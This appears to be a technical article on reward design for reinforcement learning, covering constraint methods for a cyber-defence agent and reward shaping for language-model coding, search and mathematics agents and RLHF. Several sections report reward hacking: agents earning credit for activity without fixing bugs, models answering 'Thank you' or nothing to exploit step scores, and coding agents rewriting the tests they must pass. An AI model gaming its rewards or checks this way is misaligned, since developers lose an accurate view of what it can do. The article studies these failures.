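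No method appears to help integrity against the exploring attacker on 61 machines, but the integrity defence may have worked without lowering total damage, because of how the damage measure is weighted. Disrupting the database server counts as 0.8, because it harms confidentiality (weight 0.6) and availability (0.2), while disrupting the front-end server counts as only 0.4. An attacker shut out of the two integrity servers can still disrupt the database, but one shut out of the two confidentiality servers can disrupt only the front end. The second attacker should therefore do half as much damage, which fits the figures of about 0.31 and 0.61.

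Mixing greatly harmed the rest of the network when the objective was availability. On 61 machines, the adaptive defender's average CAGE 2 reward was −17,074, compared with −2,358 for the original agent and −9,248 for a defender that only monitors. By the original reward, it was worse than no defence. With α = 1 the figure was −47,764, which is lower than the published formula allows. The formula subtracts at most 72 points per step, or 36,000 per episode, even if the attacker holds all 61 machines and disrupts one on every step. The simulator probably subtracts the 10-point penalty separately for each disrupted machine.

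It is unclear whether the bonus got a fair test. The agents trained with the bonus used the same PPO settings as the original agents and the same range of λ on every network. Training time grew with the network, but so did the number of available actions, from 178 to 673. On the largest network, the alignment scores for confidentiality and integrity were both higher with λ = 3 than with λ = 1.5, so a value above 3 might have helped. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too rare or too weak relative to the main reward, but they did not test this with larger bonuses or longer training on the same network.

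Mixing also had the advantage of using more information. The program scored every action for π_align, while the agents trained with the bonus had to discover which actions earned it. The experiment therefore compares a hand-written rule with a learned one.

Five runs are enough to establish a difference as large as the fall in the alignment score from 0.90 to 0.06. By the formula for comparing training methods, five runs can reliably detect differences of about 1.8 times the standard deviation between runs. The difference in damage, 0.35 versus 0.32, may be due to chance.

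### What the designer still has to supply

| Method | Information about the requirement | Number or rule to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | A cost for each unwanted event | A weight λ |
| Lagrange multiplier | A cost for each unwanted event | A limit d and a step size η |
| Training bonus | A test of whether an action helps | A weight λ |
| Run-time mixing | A score for each action's effect on each objective | A mixing weight α |
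| Adaptive mixing | The same scores, and a way to detect disruptions | A rule for changing α |

A limit is easier to explain than a weight, but it can still be hard to choose. Some researchers first train an agent without constraints to learn what costs are typical. Roy and colleagues avoid this step by setting the cost to 1 when a particular behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so the limit is a frequency, such as 1 per cent of steps on lava. The limit of 50 restores in Silva's experiment was a stress test for the simulator, and a real organisation would have to set its own limit based on its service agreements and staffing.

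Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits only for requirements that are not negotiable. If a few more restores would be acceptable for a much safer network, a penalty better matches what the designer wants. They also warn that an agent that stays within a limit in training may exceed it in use. For a network defender, this could happen when a new attacker makes more restores necessary.

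## Partial credit in the training of coding agents

When developers train language models to fix software bugs, the models often cannot fix any at first. A limit or penalty can rule out unwanted ways of doing a task, but it does not help an agent that cannot do the task at all. Developers may then add partial credit, a form of reward shaping, for steps that usually come before a repair.

### Why eight failures teach nothing

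*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning task. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete, when a program checks it, for example by running tests on the code. Developers commonly set γ to 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards. A coding agent also issues commands, and their output becomes part of the text.

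Most current training uses PPO or *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which does without PPO's separate network for estimating returns. Instead, the model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Aᵢ is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows three groups of eight attempts to fix one bug.

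| Result and reward | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All fail; 1 for a repair, 0 otherwise | Eight 0s | All 0 |
| One succeeds; same reward | One 1, seven 0s | 2.65 for the success, −0.38 for each failure |
| All fail; credit for the share of tests passed | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, five 0s | 2.12, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71 for each of the rest |

In the first group, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed. Partial credit restores a learning signal in the third group because some failed attempts came closer to succeeding than others.

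Groups of attempts that provide no learning signal can make up most of training. Verma's guide *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that made eight attempts at each hard mathematics problem. On about 70 per cent of training steps, every attempt failed. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the model was learning on the other steps. Every attempt can also fail because the token limit is too low. In a simple arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before it was complete. With a limit of 1,024, the reward rose to 2.96 out of about 3, so the task had not needed reward shaping.

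The formula divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards, so making a bonus small does not make it harmless. If all eight attempts fail, a bonus of 0.01 for editing a file produces the same advantages as a bonus of 1. Potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, has no effect if the program adds up the rewards for each attempt. All eight attempts start from the same prompt, so the shaping adds the same total to each, and subtracting the mean removes it. Partial credit is useful here only if it ranks some failures above others, which means giving up that guarantee.

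### The bug-fixing agent

Verma trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in public code repositories. The agent typed commands in a sealed container without internet access, where it could read and edit files and run programs. Each attempt ended with a run of the repository's own tests to check whether the repair had worked.

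| Run | Main changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Reward only for passing the tests | Collapsed in about 30 steps; outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| SW2 | A brake on the loss of randomness, and a penalty for drifting from the original model | Survived, with oscillations |
| SW3 | Stronger versions of both, and a new learning rate | Stable, but the reward declined |
| SW4 | Partial credit, and a new way of averaging over tokens | First stable reward signal, then early overfitting |
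| SW5 | More bugs, and a constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| SW6 | A lower, gradually falling learning rate, a stronger brake, and at most ten turns per attempt | Stable for 146 steps, with no new ability to fix bugs |

The partial credit rewarded signs of work, such as editing a file, running the tests and producing a diff (a list of changes to the code). It gave failed attempts different scores, which kept training going. According to Verma, the agent then made more edits, ran more tests and produced more diffs, but fixed nothing. When SW6 stopped, only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test.

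Verma concludes that shaping itself was not at fault. Partial credit served its first purpose of creating a signal, but that signal rewarded activity more than repair.

### Testing that explanation

The figures for SW6 only partly fit this explanation. The agent's average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at step 146, but it should have risen if the agent had been earning more and more credit for activity. The agent may already have been earning most of the available activity credit by step 16. In that case, the eight attempts in a group would again have had nearly equal scores, and the training signal would have become weak rather than misleading. Verma's account of SW6 describes the rise in activity but gives no counts, so it is not enough to show whether this happened.

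The six runs also cannot isolate the effect of partial credit. SW4 changed the averaging as well as the reward, and SW6 changed at least four settings, although Verma presents the runs as a series with one change per version. Verma lists five other causes for the lack of learning: successes were too rare, the model was too small for bugs that span a whole repository, there were too few bugs to train on, the final reward did not show which of about ten turns had mattered, and nothing checked the work along the way. An appendix to the book states that SW4 had fixed the learning problem and that SW6 then reached the limit of the model's capacity.

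A direct experiment would replace the credit for activity with credit for the share of failing tests that an attempt repairs. None of the six runs did this, and it might not have been enough. If 5 per cent of attempts pass a test, spread evenly over the bugs, only about a third of groups of eight contain at least one such attempt. The real fraction was probably lower, because the highest rewards in SW6 kept coming from the same few bugs.

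Verma's experiments with a search agent support the explanation better. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions using a search tool. Its reward was the sum of five terms: overlap with the correct answer (the *F1 score*), a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. The agent could raise its reward by earning the bonus and reducing the penalties, without answering correctly.

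Verma then made the extra terms depend on the answer:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (extra terms)

The function σ is the squeezing function that Müller and Kudenko used for their potentials. A completely wrong answer now earns none of the extra terms, and a perfect one earns 73 per cent of them. In comparison runs, agents trained on the F1 score alone, without shaping, searched excessively and collapsed. Agents trained on the plain sum did not collapse, but they did worse than those trained on the gated reward.

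The size of these effects is uncertain. Two later evaluations of one of these agents, each using 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. Verma has not resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the drop in score that revealed the problem with the summed reward.

Gating would not have helped the bug-fixing agent. Verma points out that when every attempt fails, the gate stays closed and the group again has no training signal. The gate also switches off the penalties, so a completely wrong answer gets the same reward after twenty searches as after one. For tasks where success is rare, Verma recommends always enforcing safety and format rules, and giving partial credit only for progress that a program can confirm.

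### Scoring each step of an answer

A *process reward model* is a second model that estimates progress by scoring each step of an answer. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get its training data. People can label individual steps as right or wrong, or a program can complete the answer many times from each step and count how often the result is correct. The second way is cheaper, but its labels are often worse.

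*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) investigates why training on such scores so often fails, using mathematics problems rather than code. The standard method gives each step a return equal to the sum of its own score and all later scores. The paper proposes using the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score as its return, and later steps receive 0.

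The table applies both rules to a wrong answer from the training runs. The answer's first three steps only plan the solution. In training, the program also subtracts an average over other answers to the same problem.

| Step | Score | Return as a sum | Return as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
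| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Training on the sum makes planning more likely and solving less likely, even though the plan led to a wrong answer. The model learns to plan and never solve anything. Any extra step with a positive score raises the sum, so the model can collect reward by adding easy steps, as the bicycle agent did by circling. An extra step can never raise the minimum. The minimum also stays within the range of a single score, however long the answer is, which makes training more stable.

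In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version that needs no other change to the training program. It multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/T)/Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The program then adds up the weighted scores as usual. With a small T (they used 0.1), the lowest score gets nearly all the weight.

With the ordinary sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The next table shows the best results for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The last column leaves out the AMC23 benchmark.

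| Training signal | Published average | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The advantage of the combined signal comes almost entirely from AMC23, which appears from the scores to have only 40 questions. The reported average of 49.3 also appears to be an error, since the five scores average 48.3, the same as for checked answers alone. On two other models, the combined signal beat checked answers by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so some benefit is likely. The gain in speed is larger, since training with step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in only about 30 per cent as many training steps.

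The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When step scores were the only reward, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the main run, this happened at step 270. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. The minimum does not remove the incentive to stop early. In the example above, an answer that stopped after the third step would have a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty answer fails that check.

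### Reshaping a learned score

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Researchers in this field often use "reward shaping" to mean passing the learned score through a mathematical function before training on it, rather than adding hand-designed bonuses as in the other cases. The function adds no new information about the task.

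Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such functions. They recommend one that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r of the new answer with the score r_ref of an answer from the model as it was before this training:

R = σ(r − r_ref)

In the usual statistical model of preferences, this reward is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. If the scores are equal, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 4 points gives 0.982 and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997, so raising an already high score adds almost nothing to the reward. The reward model is least trustworthy at very high scores, which also make returns harder to estimate. Bates and colleagues had this estimation problem with PPO in Yawning Titan.

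The transformation preserves the order of any two answers to the same prompt, at least with a single reference answer, but not the order of policies. A policy that always leads by 2 points earns 0.88, while one that leads by 6 half the time and by 0 otherwise earns only 0.75, although its average lead is higher. Because the transformed reward has a lower bound, an answer that trails by 4 points earns 0.018 and one that trails by 8 earns 0.0003, so training barely penalizes a terrible answer more than a bad one. A developer who cares about the worst outcomes would need a separate safeguard.

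The main experiment used PPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters. Another language model judged how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with a correction for length. It also graded the trained model on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (per cent) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Learned score, unchanged | 0.1 | 1.93 |
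| Score clipped to a band around its running average | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Most of the difference between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent, both measured after one full pass through the training data, comes from avoiding a collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the best version a run produces. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so the developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. A bound alone is not enough, since clipping also has one and failed, possibly because its band moves with the scores.

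PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no separate network for estimating returns. This fits the idea that PAR helps partly by making returns easier for that network to estimate. Two of the researchers also judged 200 answers from a PAR-trained model. They found win rates of 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the automatic judge's 68.5, but they agreed on only 78 per cent of the answers.

### How common these failures are

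In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort the known failures into four levels. A model can exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit a judge's weaknesses, or interfere with the environment. A coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass is interfering with the environment. The classification does not measure how often these failures happen.

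Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone. In the main comparison by Fu and colleagues, five of nine PPO set-ups ended with a win rate of 0.1 per cent or less. Three of the four base models they trained with PPO on unchanged scores showed reward hacking. Both studies used small models in experiments designed to study the problem, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial systems, whose developers monitor training and can stop it early.

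Models can also exploit rewards from a program that checks the result. Wang and colleagues point out that such a program usually checks only the final answer, so a guess with invented reasoning can receive the same reward as a real solution. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined checked answers with doubled step scores, the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers that happened to end correctly, and training collapsed within five steps. Counting the repetitive answers as wrong did not help much, because the model produced other kinds of repetition that the filter missed.
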